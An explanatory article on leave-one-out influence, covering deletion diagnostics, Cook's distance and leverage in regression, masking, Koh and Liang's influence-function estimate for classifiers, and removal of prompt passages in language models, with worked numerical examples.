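# Leave-one-out influence: what removing a training example or a prompt example reveals about what a model relies on

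## What it means to leave one example out

Leave-one-out influence measures how much a machine-learning model's output depends on a single example. To compute it, a researcher removes the example, keeps everything else the same, and compares the new result with the old one. The idea comes from statistics. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces it to the deletion diagnostics that Cook and Weisberg described for regression in 1982. Researchers now also apply it to image classifiers and language models, usually to learn which data a particular answer depends on.

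The mean of 2, 4 and 12 is 6. Leaving out the 12 changes it to 3, leaving out the 4 changes it to 7, and leaving out the 2 changes it to 8, so the 12 has the most influence on the mean. An example's influence depends on the other data and on the procedure that turns the data into a result. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* compares the mean of a sample of incomes with the median, the value in the middle. If the highest earner made ten times as much, the mean would rise steeply and the median would not move. Similarly, replacing the 12 with 120 raises the mean of the three numbers from 6 to 42 but leaves the median at 4.

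### Loss before and after

Training a model follows the same pattern on a larger scale. The *training set* is the examples the model learns from, such as photographs labeled with what they show. The *parameters* are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A mean has one parameter, and a large language model has billions. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and training adjusts the parameters to make it small on the training set. *Retraining* means training again on changed data. The *query* is the input whose prediction someone wants to explain, and much of the literature calls it the test point.

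With these terms, Hammoudeh and Lowd define the leave-one-out (LOO) influence of an example on a query as a difference between two losses:

LOO influence = (loss on the query after removing the example) − (loss on the query before removing it)

A positive value means the loss on the query rose when the example was removed, so the example was *helpful* for that query. A negative value means the loss fell, so the example was *harmful*. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses these terms in the same way, while other authors call the examples proponents and opponents.

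The mean can serve as a model here. Suppose that it predicts 6 for every input, and that the loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the true value. For a query with the true value 5, the loss is (5 − 6)² = 1. Without the 12 the prediction is 3 and the loss is (5 − 3)² = 4, which gives an influence of +3. The other values follow in the same way:

| Removed example | New prediction | Influence on a query of 5 | Influence on a query of 4 | Self-influence |
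|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | +8 | +12 | +20 |
| 4 | 7 | +3 | +5 | +5 |
| 12 | 3 | +3 | −3 | +45 |

The 12 is helpful for one query and harmful for the other, although the training set is the same in both columns. It also has the same influence as the 4 on the query of 5, even though removing the 4 raises the prediction and removing the 12 lowers it. The loss depends on the size of an error but not its direction, so two examples with equal influence may have moved the prediction in opposite directions.

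The last column gives each example's *self-influence*, its influence on the model's loss on that same example. The 12 has by far the largest self-influence, because a model built from only 2 and 4 predicts it poorly. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that two research groups separately adopted this quantity as a definition of memorisation.

Which examples count as helpful depends on the label used to compute the query's loss, and that label need not be the true one. Suppose a filter wrongly marks an email as spam. If a researcher computes the loss against the correct label, the helpful examples are those that pushed the filter towards the right answer. If the researcher uses the filter's prediction instead, they are those that pushed it towards the mistake, which are usually the ones an explanation of the mistake should identify.

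The sign given to helpful examples also differs between publications. Koh and Liang's main score measures how the loss changes when an example receives slightly more weight. Extra weight on a helpful example lowers the loss, so helpful examples have negative scores. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, therefore treat the lowest scores as the most helpful. *Influential Instances* uses absolute values, which have no sign. From here on, a positive score means that an example is helpful, whatever sign the original work used.

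### Explaining a prediction by examples

An influential example is one kind of *instance-based explanation*, which explains a model's output by pointing to particular examples. Nearest neighbours, another kind, are the training examples most similar to the query. They support explanations such as "the model labelled this picture a cat because similar pictures had the label cat". Prototypes are typical members of a class, such as a handful of ordinary cats. A counterfactual example is close to the query but gets a different answer from the model. For a rejected loan application, it could be a similar application with a slightly higher income that the model accepts. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) adds semi-factuals, which are far from the query but get the same answer. *Comparables XAI* (2026) still lists prototypes, neighbours and counterfactual examples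 as the typical choices.

The word "counterfactual" can be confusing here because it describes both leaving an example out and a "counterfactual example", which is a changed input given to the same model. Leave-one-out influence on training data compares models trained with and without an example on the same input.

Influential examples often look odd as explanations. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) checked whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the class the model had predicted for the query. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of removal without retraining, averaged only 0.37 out of 1. A measure based on the angle between loss gradients (the directions in which each example would push the parameters) scored 0.996. In one comparison in *RelatIF* (2020), the same high-loss training image ranked as most influential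 for every test image shown. Schoenegger and Roth add that the highest-ranked examples tend to repeat each other. By their measure of relevance, common ways of picking a few examples from an influence ranking often did worse than picking at random.

These results count against using influence to find convincing illustrations, but a plain similarity search has a worse defect as an explanation of the model. Hanawa and colleagues also tested whether each method's rankings changed when the trained model was replaced with one that had random parameters. Influence functions passed this test, but distance between raw inputs necessarily failed because its calculation never involves the model.

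The more familiar alternative is to explain a prediction by the features of its input, such as the pixels of an image or the income on a loan application. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Instance explanations*, compare the two approaches using a data table with one row per example and one column per feature, where feature methods hold out columns and leave-one-out methods hold out rows. For a refused loan, a feature method might point to the applicant's low income, while an influence method might point to the record of an earlier borrower who defaulted. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a third family of methods, which scores internal parts of the model. They argue that all three use much the same techniques, including removal, and differ mainly in what they remove.

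### Removing from the training set or from the prompt

Once a model has been trained, deleting a training example from the dataset doesn't remove its effect on the model's parameters. To measure that effect, a researcher has to train a second model without the example, run both models on the same query and compare their losses. To isolate the example's effect, both training runs should use the same model design, training procedure, other training data and seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

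A language model can also receive examples in its prompt, along with documents or other material. To remove one of these, the researcher deletes the text and runs the same model again, without retraining. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) score a piece of the prompt by how much the log probability of the model's original response falls when the piece is removed. Since a language model's loss is usually the negative log probability, this is again the loss after removal minus the loss before. If a response has a probability of 0.8 with a passage and 0.2 without it, the passage's influence is about +1.39, using natural logarithms.

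Researchers also have to choose how to measure a change in the output. Liu and colleagues hold the original response fixed and measure how much less likely it becomes. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) have the model answer four more times and count how often it still gives the answer that the removed text pointed to. The probability can drop a lot without changing the answer, so a passage may have clear influence by the first measure and none by the second.

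A prompt is part of the model's input, so removing a piece of it is strictly a form of feature explanation, which is how Liu and colleagues classify it. The arithmetic is the same as for training data, but the result shows how one finished model responds to its prompt rather than how a training procedure responds to its data.

### What "reliance" can mean

Leave-one-out influence measures only one of at least three relations that people call "reliance". It measures *dependence*, where the output would change if the example were absent. It does not measure *sufficiency*, where the example would be enough to produce the output without the others, or *resemblance*, where the example looks like the query or contains the same statement as the answer. A high or low influence therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on the example in either of those other senses.

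A passage can easily be sufficient for an answer without the answer depending on it, or the reverse. Suppose a prompt asks when a bridge opened, and two passages both give the year. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both have an influence near zero, although either would be enough by itself. Now suppose the prompt asks where the bridge's designer was born, and one passage names the designer while another gives the designer's birthplace. Removing either passage spoils the answer, but neither is enough by itself. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, therefore measure the two properties separately, recording accuracy with the top-ranked passages removed and with only those passages kept.

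Formal definitions of "necessary" can require more than dependence. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines the term for sets of input features. A set is sufficient if the prediction stays close to the original when those features are fixed and the rest are averaged out. It is necessary if averaging out the set brings the prediction close to a baseline that uses no input features. An example can have a large leave-one-out influence and still be far from necessary in this sense, because removing it can change the output a lot without bringing it close to such a baseline.

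*Integrated Influence* (2025) treats the bridge problem as a flaw in the method. Removing an example takes away only what is unique to it, since whatever it shares with other examples stays in the data, and the paper calls the resulting scores biased. This complaint is fair if the aim is to divide credit among everything that contributed. But if the question is what would happen without this one example, zero is the correct score for each of the two passages about the bridge.

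A passage can also score zero because the model has the information from elsewhere. Trinh and colleagues point out that a low score may mean that the passage is irrelevant, or that the model learned the same fact in training. Zhou and colleagues say that their removal test measures dependence, "not internal reliance". If a text reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, it counts as having no influence, even if the model used it to compute the answer.

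Resemblance between a source and an output is the easiest relation to check by eye, and perhaps the most misleading. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support an output, from contributive ones, which helped to produce it. A citation may be accurate and still have had no effect on the answer. A source can also contribute to a statement without supporting it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a passage and makes a false statement. No source supports the statement, but removing the misread passage would show that it caused the error.

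An estimate of influence can be high because a training example resembles the query, even if the model did not rely on that example. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on invented facts, so they knew which documents could be the source of a correct answer. They then added distractors, which copied the format of the query but did not contain the answer. With one document per fact, an estimator called TRAK found about 90% of the true sources without distractors and almost none with them.

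### The cost of an exact answer

Measuring the influence of each of *n* training examples takes *n* + 1 training runs, one on the full data and one for each example left out. *Influential Instances* does this for a small model that predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements. The model has 222 training examples, so the process takes 223 runs. If a model takes a day to train and has 1,000 training examples, the runs would take almost three years without parallel computing. Further queries add little computation if all the models are saved, because each new query only has to be run through them.

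Chance differences between training runs increase the computation needed to measure an example's influence. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a direct check on GPT-2 small, a language model tiny by current standards, with 1,024 training sequences. The experiment tested the removal of only 50 of them, but it repeated everything with 50 seeds to average out the noise, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs. Yu and colleagues call this kind of check computationally prohibitive for large models.

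Leaving out prompt examples takes far less computation than leaving out training examples. Testing each of *n* examples in a prompt takes *n* + 1 forward passes (single runs of the model over a text), so twenty examples need 21. Liu and colleagues warn that when a prompt contains many passages, this can still take orders of magnitude more computation than generating the response.

Leaving out two or more examples at a time would reveal redundancy like that of the two passages about the bridge, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A training set of 1,000 examples has 499,500 pairs. Testing every subset of *n* examples takes 2ⁿ runs, which is manageable for ten examples in a prompt (1,024 runs) but infeasible for even a small training set.

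For some models, a formula can replace the repeated runs. Removing a number *x* from a list of *n* numbers changes their mean by (mean − *x*)/(*n* − 1). For the 12 in the opening case, the change is (6 − 12)/2 = −3, so we know the mean falls from 6 to 3 without adding up the remaining numbers again. Linear regression has a similar exact formula.

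## Linear regression: removing a point exactly

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. Its usual training method, least squares, chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors on the training data. The simplest version has one feature *x* and one parameter, a slope *b*, and predicts *bx*. The least-squares slope is the sum of *x* times the target *y* over all the training points, divided by the sum of *x*².

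The least-squares line through the origin for the four points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (10, 5) has slope Σxy/Σx² = 64/114 = 0.561. The first three points lie exactly on a line with slope 1, and the last lies well below that line. Without (10, 5), both sums are 14 and the slope is 1, so removing that point raises the slope by 0.439.

As with the mean, the same point can be harmful for one query and helpful for another. Removing (10, 5) lowers the squared error from 3.08 to 0 for a query at *x* = 4 whose true value is 4, but raises it from 0.24 to 16 for a query at *x* = 8 whose true value is also 4.

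### Deriving the formula

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, showed that a single fit to the full data is enough to calculate exactly how removing any one point would change the regression. Even with thousands of points, there is no need to refit the regression for each one. The derivation is short when there is only a slope to fit.

Let *S* be the sum of *x*² over all the points and *T* the sum of *x* times *y*. Let *b* be the slope on the full data and *b′* the slope after removing one point (*x*, *y*). The two slopes satisfy

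*S b* = *T*

(*S* − *x*²) *b′* = *T* − *xy*

Moving the term with *x*² to the right-hand side of the second equation gives *S b′* = *T* − *x*(*y* − *b′x*). Subtracting the first equation then gives

*b′* − *b* = −*x r* / *S*, where *r* = *y* − *b′x*

Here *r* is the error at the removed point for a model trained without it. For (10, 5), that model predicts 10, so *r* = −5 and the change is 10 × 5/114 = 0.439, as before.

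The equation is not yet useful, because computing *r* requires the new slope. The full fit supplies only the ordinary residual, *e* = *y* − *bx*. Multiplying both sides of the equation by *x* gives the change in the prediction at the removed point, and from this it follows that *e* = (1 − *h*) *r*, where *h* = *x*²/*S*. Replacing *r* with *e*/(1 − *h*) leaves only quantities from the full fit:

*b′* − *b* = −*x e* / (*S* (1 − *h*))

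The number *h* is the point's *leverage*, which measures how strongly its own label determines the fitted value at that point. The leverage of (10, 5) is 100/114 = 0.877, so raising its label by 1 would raise the fitted value at *x* = 10 by 0.877. The point lies 5 units below the line through the other three. Including the point brings the line 88% of the way down to it, leaving a residual of −0.614. Dividing this residual by 1 − *h* = 0.123 recovers the original gap of −5.

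The same steps work for any number of parameters. The input becomes a vector *xᵢ* of features, *S* becomes the matrix *XᵀX*, which holds the sums of products of features over all the points, and multiplying by the inverse of that matrix replaces dividing by *S*:

change in parameters = −(*XᵀX*)⁻¹ *xᵢ eᵢ* / (1 − *hᵢ*), where *hᵢ* = *xᵢᵀ*(*XᵀX*)⁻¹*xᵢ*

The mean is the special case in which every *x* is 1. Each point then has a leverage of 1/*n*, and the formula reduces to the earlier one for the mean. The formula is undefined when a point's leverage is 1, because the remaining points are too few, or too alike, to determine all the parameters.

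### Leverage and residuals

Leverage depends on the inputs and not on the labels. As Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), a set of lecture notes, puts it, a regression on the same inputs has the same leverages whether it predicts economic mobility or sightings of Bigfoot. In a regression with an intercept (a constant added to every prediction), leverage grows as a point moves away from the average input. The leverages always add up to the number of parameters. In the four-point example they add up to 1, and (10, 5) accounts for most of it:

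| Point | Residual | Leverage | Slope without the point | Exact change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.439 | 0.009 | 0.558 | −0.004 |
| (2, 2) | 0.877 | 0.035 | 0.545 | −0.016 |
| (3, 3) | 1.316 | 0.079 | 0.524 | −0.038 |
| (10, 5) | −0.614 | 0.877 | 1.000 | +0.439 |

The point with the largest residual is (3, 3), although it lies exactly on the line through (1, 1) and (2, 2). Hammoudeh and Lowd describe several early methods for finding outliers that picked the point with the largest residual. That rule would pick the wrong point here. A point with high leverage pulls the line toward itself, so its residual can be small even when the point distorts the fit.

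High leverage alone doesn't make a point influential either. In an example from the Carnegie Mellon University notes, a line fitted to a cloud of points has a slope of 1.96. Adding a point far outside the cloud in both *x* and *y*, but in line with it, changes the slope only to 2.00. Adding instead a point whose *x* and *y* values are ordinary separately but unusual together changes it to 1.69. The deletion formula accounts for both cases because it multiplies the residual by a factor that grows with leverage.

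A single point can move a least-squares fit by any amount. Lowering the label of (10, 5) by 1 lowers the slope by 10/114 = 0.088, and lowering it by 1,000 lowers the slope by 88. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that minimising the median squared error instead of the mean gives a fit that can withstand bad values in up to half of the data.

### Giving a point slightly less weight

Statisticians were already leaving out observations one at a time before Cook's paper, but they did it to judge an estimate's uncertainty and correct its bias. Their method, the *jackknife*, recomputes the estimate without each observation in turn. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memo, Jaeckel (1972) treated leaving out an observation as reducing its weight to zero, then considered reducing the weight by only a tiny amount, which replaces the repeated calculations with a derivative.

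In 1974 the statistician Frank Hampel published a closely related idea, the *influence curve*, which plots how strongly an estimate would respond to a tiny amount of extra data at each possible value. The curve for the mean is a straight line that rises without limit, while the curve for the median is flat on either side of the middle, which is why a tenfold increase in the highest income leaves the median unchanged.

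For a regression slope, the infinitesimal approach estimates the effect of removal as −*x e*/*S*, which is the exact formula without the factor 1/(1 − *h*). For the point (10, 5), the estimate is 10 × 0.614/114 = 0.054, about an eighth of the true change of 0.439. For the other three points, which have small leverages, the estimate is within about 8% of the exact change.

Reducing the weight of (10, 5) in steps shows where the estimate goes wrong. With weight *w* on that point, the slope is (14 + 50*w*)/(14 + 100*w*). The infinitesimal estimate takes the rate of change at full weight and assumes that it stays the same all the way to zero:

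| Weight on (10, 5) | Actual slope | Slope from the infinitesimal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.588 |
| 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.615 |

Almost half of the change comes from removing the last tenth of the point's weight. As the weight falls, the line moves away from the point, so the point's residual grows. The total weight of the data also shrinks, so each further reduction has a larger effect. The estimate holds the residual and the total weight at their starting values.

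The estimate equals the exact change multiplied by 1 − *h*. With 1,000 points and ten parameters, the average leverage is 0.01, so for a typical point the estimate is only about 1% too small. This fits Jaeckel's finding that the two kinds of jackknife agree in large samples for many estimates. But the error is largest for points with high leverage, which are often the ones an analyst most wants to find. Jaeckel's discussion of the variance of a regression slope assumed that no small group of points contributes an unduly large share of the sum of squared inputs, whereas in the example one point contributes 100 of the 114.

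Machine-learning researchers later returned to the approach because refitting large models many times took too much computation. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues used it in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) to approximate the repeated fits needed for cross-validation, which tests a model on data held out of training. Koh and Liang used it to estimate how removing training examples affects classifiers, for which no exact formula like the one for linear regression is available.

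### Cook's distance

When a regression has several parameters, removing a point changes all of them at once, and the changes may be in different units. Cook combined them into one number for each point, now known as Cook's distance:

*Dᵢ* = (sum of the squared changes in all the fitted values) / (*p s*²)

Here *p* is the number of parameters and *s*² is the estimated variance of the noise, which is the sum of squared residuals divided by *n* − *p*. The deletion formula turns this into an expression that needs no refitting:

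*Dᵢ* = (*tᵢ*² / *p*) × *hᵢ* / (1 − *hᵢ*)

The term *tᵢ* is the *studentized residual*, the residual divided by its standard error, *s*√(1 − *hᵢ*). It measures how badly the point fits, while the fraction containing *hᵢ* measures how much the point can move the fit because of its position.

Cook chose this scale so that an analyst could compare the effect of removing a point with the ordinary uncertainty of the fit. A 50% confidence region, for example, is a range of parameter values built by a method that captures the true values half the time. If *D* equals the median of the *F*-distribution with *p* and *n* − *p* degrees of freedom, removing the point moves the estimated parameters to the edge of that region. Cook suggested that in an uncomplicated analysis, each removal should leave the estimates well within the 10% region. The Carnegie Mellon notes call the 10% figure arbitrary and add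 that the comparison isn't really a hypothesis test.

In the four-point example, (10, 5) has a Cook's distance of 21.4, and removing it moves the slope outside the 98% region. The next largest distance is 0.16, for (3, 3).

Points can have the same Cook's distance for different reasons. Cook describes four hypothetical points with equal distances, whose studentized residuals are 1, 1.7, 3 and 5.2 and whose leverages are 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. An analyst could reject the two with the largest residuals as outliers, but would have to look at the inputs to learn why the other two matter. Cook therefore recommends printing the studentized residual and the leverage term beside the distance.

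Cook also applied the measure to a dataset that relates American employment in each year from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year 1956 had the largest studentized residual and 1962 had the highest leverage, but 1951 had the largest Cook's distance. Removing 1951 moved the parameter estimates to the edge of the 35% region. Cook pointed out that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War, which might explain its unusual position.

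In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980), Cook and Weisberg gave the general reason for such checks, which is that a few unusual cases can shape a fitted model more than the overall relationship between the variables does. Koh and Liang credit Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, with the result behind their own estimate.

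Cook's distance has no sign and isn't specific to any query, so it can't show whether a point helped or harmed a particular prediction. Cook also gave a version for single predictions, which compares the change in a prediction with that prediction's uncertainty. By this measure, no prediction changes more than the one at the removed point, so if that change is small, every other prediction also changes little relative to its uncertainty.

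### Adding a second copy

Suppose the dataset contains (10, 5) twice. The sums become 114 and 214, and the slope is 114/214 = 0.533. Removing one copy returns the slope to 0.561, a change of 0.029. Removing both returns it to 1, a change of 0.467. The effects of the two single removals add up to 0.057, about an eighth of the effect of removing the pair.

The exact effect of removing one copy is 0.029, so this problem is separate from the error in the infinitesimal estimate. A model trained without that copy still has the other one, so it predicts 5.61 at *x* = 10 instead of 10. The removed copy's error is then −0.61 rather than −5, which makes its influence smaller. Cook's distance for each copy is 0.22, compared with 21.4 for the single point. With ten copies, removing one would move the slope by less than 0.001, but removing all ten would move it by 0.493.

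Statisticians call this effect *masking*. The copies are like the two passages that both gave the year the bridge opened. Removing all the low-scoring points together could produce a very different line.

The infinitesimal estimate doesn't help with masking. It gives 0.015 for each copy and, because it treats effects as additive, 0.031 for the pair. The true effect of removing the pair is fifteen times larger. Leverage makes the individual estimates too small, and adding them doesn't account for how each copy makes up for the loss of the other.

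Points can mask each other without being identical. The Carnegie Mellon notes warn that removing one member of a cluster may change a model very little, while removing the whole cluster changes it a great deal. This may be true of their own regression of economic mobility on the share of workers with short commutes, where seven of the ten communities with the largest Cook's distances are in North and South Dakota. Each distance measures the effect of removing one community while the other six stay in the data, so the seven together could affect the line much more than their separate scores suggest. An analyst who knows where the communities are can remove all seven and refit once, without searching through every possible group.

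## Koh and Liang's estimate of removal in classifiers

Cook's deletion formula works because removing a point from a least-squares regression leaves linear equations, which an analyst can solve directly. Logistic regression, a common classifier, turns a weighted sum of features into the probability of a class, and an analyst has to search for the best weights in many small steps. Koh and Liang used the infinitesimal approach to avoid repeating this search for every removed example.

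### From extra weight to removal

Let *L*(*z*, *θ*) be the loss on an example *z* for a model with parameters *θ*, and let *R*(*θ*) be the average loss over the *n* training examples. Training finds the parameters *θ₀* that minimise *R*. At a minimum, the gradient of *R* (the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter) is zero:

∇*R*(*θ₀*) = 0

Now give one training example *z* a small extra weight *ε*, so that training minimises *R*(*θ*) + *ε L*(*z*, *θ*) instead. The best parameters move by some amount *Δ*, and at the new minimum the gradient of the new objective is zero:

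∇*R*(*θ₀* + *Δ*) + *ε* ∇*L*(*z*, *θ₀* + *Δ*) = 0

If *ε* is small, *Δ* is small too, so each gradient is close to its old value plus its rate of change times *Δ*. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on *z* at the old parameters, *H* the Hessian of *R* (its matrix of second derivatives), and *K* the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on *z* alone. The condition becomes

∇*R*(*θ₀*) + *HΔ* + *ε*(*g* + *KΔ*) ≈ 0

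The first term is zero, and *εKΔ* is negligible because it multiplies two small quantities. Solving for *Δ* gives

*Δ* ≈ −*ε H*⁻¹*g*

The extra weight pushes the parameters in the direction −*g*, which lowers the loss on *z*. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹ converts this push into the resulting change in the parameters. The same push moves the parameters much farther in directions where the training loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply, because movement in the steeply curved directions soon raises the loss on the other examples.

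The chain rule then gives the effect on the query. If *v* is the gradient of the query's loss, that loss changes by about *vᵀΔ*, or −*ε vᵀH*⁻¹*g*. Each training example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* means setting *ε* to −1/*n*:

LOO influence ≈ (1/*n*) *vᵀH*⁻¹*g*

For least squares, the same steps give the infinitesimal estimate −*x e*/*S* for the change in slope. This estimate is too small at high leverage because it neglects the term *εKΔ*, and keeping that term would give Cook's exact formula.

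The derivation assumes first that training has reached the minimum, since otherwise ∇*R*(*θ₀*) is not zero, and second that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, curving upward in every direction. A loss with this shape has only one minimum, so retraining cannot settle at a different one, and its Hessian has an inverse. Logistic regression meets both conditions if the loss includes a small penalty on large weights, which Koh and Liang count as part of *L*. Neural networks usually violate the second assumption and often the first.

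### Logistic regression term by term

For logistic regression with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the estimate separates into parts that are easy to interpret. Let *x* and *y* be the features and label of the training example, and let *p* be the probability that the model gives to that label. Let *x′*, *y′* and *p′* be the same quantities for the query. Then

LOO influence ≈ (1/*n*) × *y y′* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p′*) × *x′ᵀH*⁻¹*x*

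The product *y y′* is +1 if the two labels match and −1 if they differ. The factor 1 − *p* is the probability the model gives to the wrong label for the training example. It is 0.01 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 99% and 0.9 if it gives that label only 10%, so, all else equal, the badly fitted example has ninety times the influence. For a given query, the factor 1 − *p′* is the same for every training example, so it affects the size of the scores but not their order.

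A spam filter that ignores the content of emails is the simplest case. Suppose that it has a single feature, which is always 1, and that 80 of its 100 training emails are spam. The best it can do without a penalty is to give every email an 80% probability of being spam, and its Hessian is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For a query that is spam, the estimates are very close to the exact effects:

| Removed email | Probability of spam afterwards | Estimated influence | Exact influence |
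|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 79/99 = 0.798 | +0.0025 | +0.00253 |
| Not spam | 80/99 = 0.808 | −0.0100 | −0.01005 |

An ordinary email has four times as much influence as a spam email because the filter gives the ordinary email's label a probability of 0.2 and the spam email's label 0.8.

The last part of the formula, *x′ᵀH*⁻¹*x*, measures similarity. Without *H*⁻¹ it would be the plain product *x′ᵀx*, which ranks training examples by their distance from the query if they all have the same length. The Hessian can reverse this ranking. Suppose two pixels are usually bright together in the training images, so the data determine the sum of their weights much more firmly than either weight alone. A training image of a 7 in which mainly the first pixel is bright will raise the first weight, and the second weight will fall to compensate. The model then becomes less confident about another 7 in which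 mainly the second pixel is bright, so the first image is harmful for the second even though they overlap and have the same label. For example, if the Hessian is 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and the images are (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), the plain product is +0.4 but *x′ᵀH*⁻¹*x* is −1.2.

Koh and Liang found this pattern in real data. They trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and computed the influence of training images on an image of a 7, both with the full formula and with parts of it left out. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative, whereas the full formula marked many of the 7s as harmful. Leaving out 1 − *p* wrongly gave high scores to many images that the full formula placed near zero. A nearest-neighbour search omits both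 parts, so it ignores how well the model already fits an image and how the remaining data would affect the model if that image were missing.

### Computing the estimate

For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows as p³. A logistic regression that Koh and Liang trained on all ten MNIST digits has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries. The Hessian of a network with ten million parameters would have 100 trillion.

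Koh and Liang never compute the full matrix, because they only need its product with particular vectors. The product *Hu* is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction *u*. A method that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes this product in about the same time as an ordinary gradient.

Koh and Liang save more work by first computing the vector *s* = *H*⁻¹*v*, which depends on the query but not on the training example, so they need it only once per query. The influence of each training example is then (1/*n*) *s* · *g*, which takes one gradient and one dot product. For 55,000 training images, this replaces 55,000 rounds of retraining with one calculation of *s* and roughly one more pass through the data. Self-influence doesn't benefit in the same way, because each example is its own query and needs its own *s*.

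There are two ways to find *s*. The first is to minimize the function ½*sᵀHs* − *vᵀs*, which is lowest at *s*. Conjugate gradients, a standard search method, does this with one Hessian-vector product per step. An exact answer can take as many steps as the model has parameters, but far fewer often give a good approximation. Each step still requires a pass through the whole training set.

The second way, stochastic estimation, avoids those full passes. If *H* were the number 0.5 and *v* were 1, then *s* would be 2. Starting from 1 and repeatedly replacing *s* with *v* + (1 − *H*)*s* gives 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. The same procedure works for matrices if the analyst first scales the loss so that its curvature never exceeds 1. At each step, Koh and Liang replace the full Hessian with that of one randomly chosen training example, which equals the full Hessian on average, and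 they reduce the noise by averaging several runs. On the ten-digit model, they got accurate results with ten runs of 5,000 steps, which used fewer samples than there were training images. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

### Comparison with real removal

To check the estimate, Koh and Liang chose an image that the ten-digit logistic regression misclassified. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, positive or negative, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, whether they computed *s* with conjugate gradients or stochastic estimation, and they report that the pattern held for other queries. This is strong evidence that the estimate works for a model that meets its assumptions. But because they selected the images by estimated influence, the test could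 reveal images that the formula ranked too high but not influential ones that it left out of the 500.

The next test violated both assumptions. Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images, on a tenth of the MNIST training set. The network had 2,616 parameters and had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The training loss also curved downward in some directions, so it lacked the bowl shape that the derivation requires. Koh and Liang therefore added 0.01 to each diagonal entry of the Hessian, a correction called *damping*, which acts like an extra penalty on large weights. For the 100 most influential images, the estimated and measured changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

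The paper's appendix suggests why the estimate can work even before training has converged. Further training would move the parameters even if no example were removed. If one approximates further training after a removal as a single step to the minimum of a quadratic fitted to the nearby loss, the resulting parameter change is the sum of two parts. One part is the influence estimate, and the other is the same whichever example is removed, so the estimate can still distinguish one example from another.

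In this test, Koh and Liang removed an image and trained for another 30,000 steps from the existing parameters, instead of training from the beginning without it. They therefore measured how a trained network changes after an image is removed from its data, which may differ from what the network would have learned if it had never seen the image. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates half the correct size could have scored just as well. Later researchers often found weaker agreement between estimated and measured changes in larger networks.

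In a third test, Koh and Liang used a support vector machine, a classifier whose usual loss has a sharp corner. This *hinge loss* is zero for examples far enough on the correct side of the boundary and rises in a straight line for the others. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so it does not reflect how close an example is to the corner, and estimates based on it greatly exaggerated the effects of removal. Koh and Liang then calculated influence using a smooth curve that closely follows the hinge, but kept the model they had trained with the original loss. For 100 influential images, as before, the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining was 0.95. It was still 0.91 with a hundred times more smoothing.

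### What influential examples revealed

Koh and Liang used influence to compare how two models reached the same correct answer. Both models learned to classify images as dogs or fish from 900 images of each. One was Inception v3, an image network that other researchers had already trained. Only its final layer learned from the new images. The other was a support vector machine that compared images by their pixels. Koh and Liang picked a photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly.

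For the support vector machine, influence fell as pixel distance grew, to almost nothing for images far from the query. Nearby fish images were mostly helpful and nearby dog images mostly harmful, so the model behaved much like a nearest-neighbour search. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception. Its two most helpful images had the same distinctive clownfish markings as the query, and some of its other most helpful images were of dogs. A dog image can help a model recognise a fish by showing which features belong to the other class.

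Both models gave the right answer, so their predictions alone would not have revealed this difference. But it comes from a single photograph, and for Inception it covers only the 1,800 images used to train the final layer. The much larger collection used to train the earlier layers was held fixed, although the network probably learned to recognise a clownfish's markings from that collection.

In a second case, Koh and Liang created the fault themselves. They trained a logistic regression on records of about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals, to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed the records of 20 children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. The resulting model misclassified many of the children in the test data.

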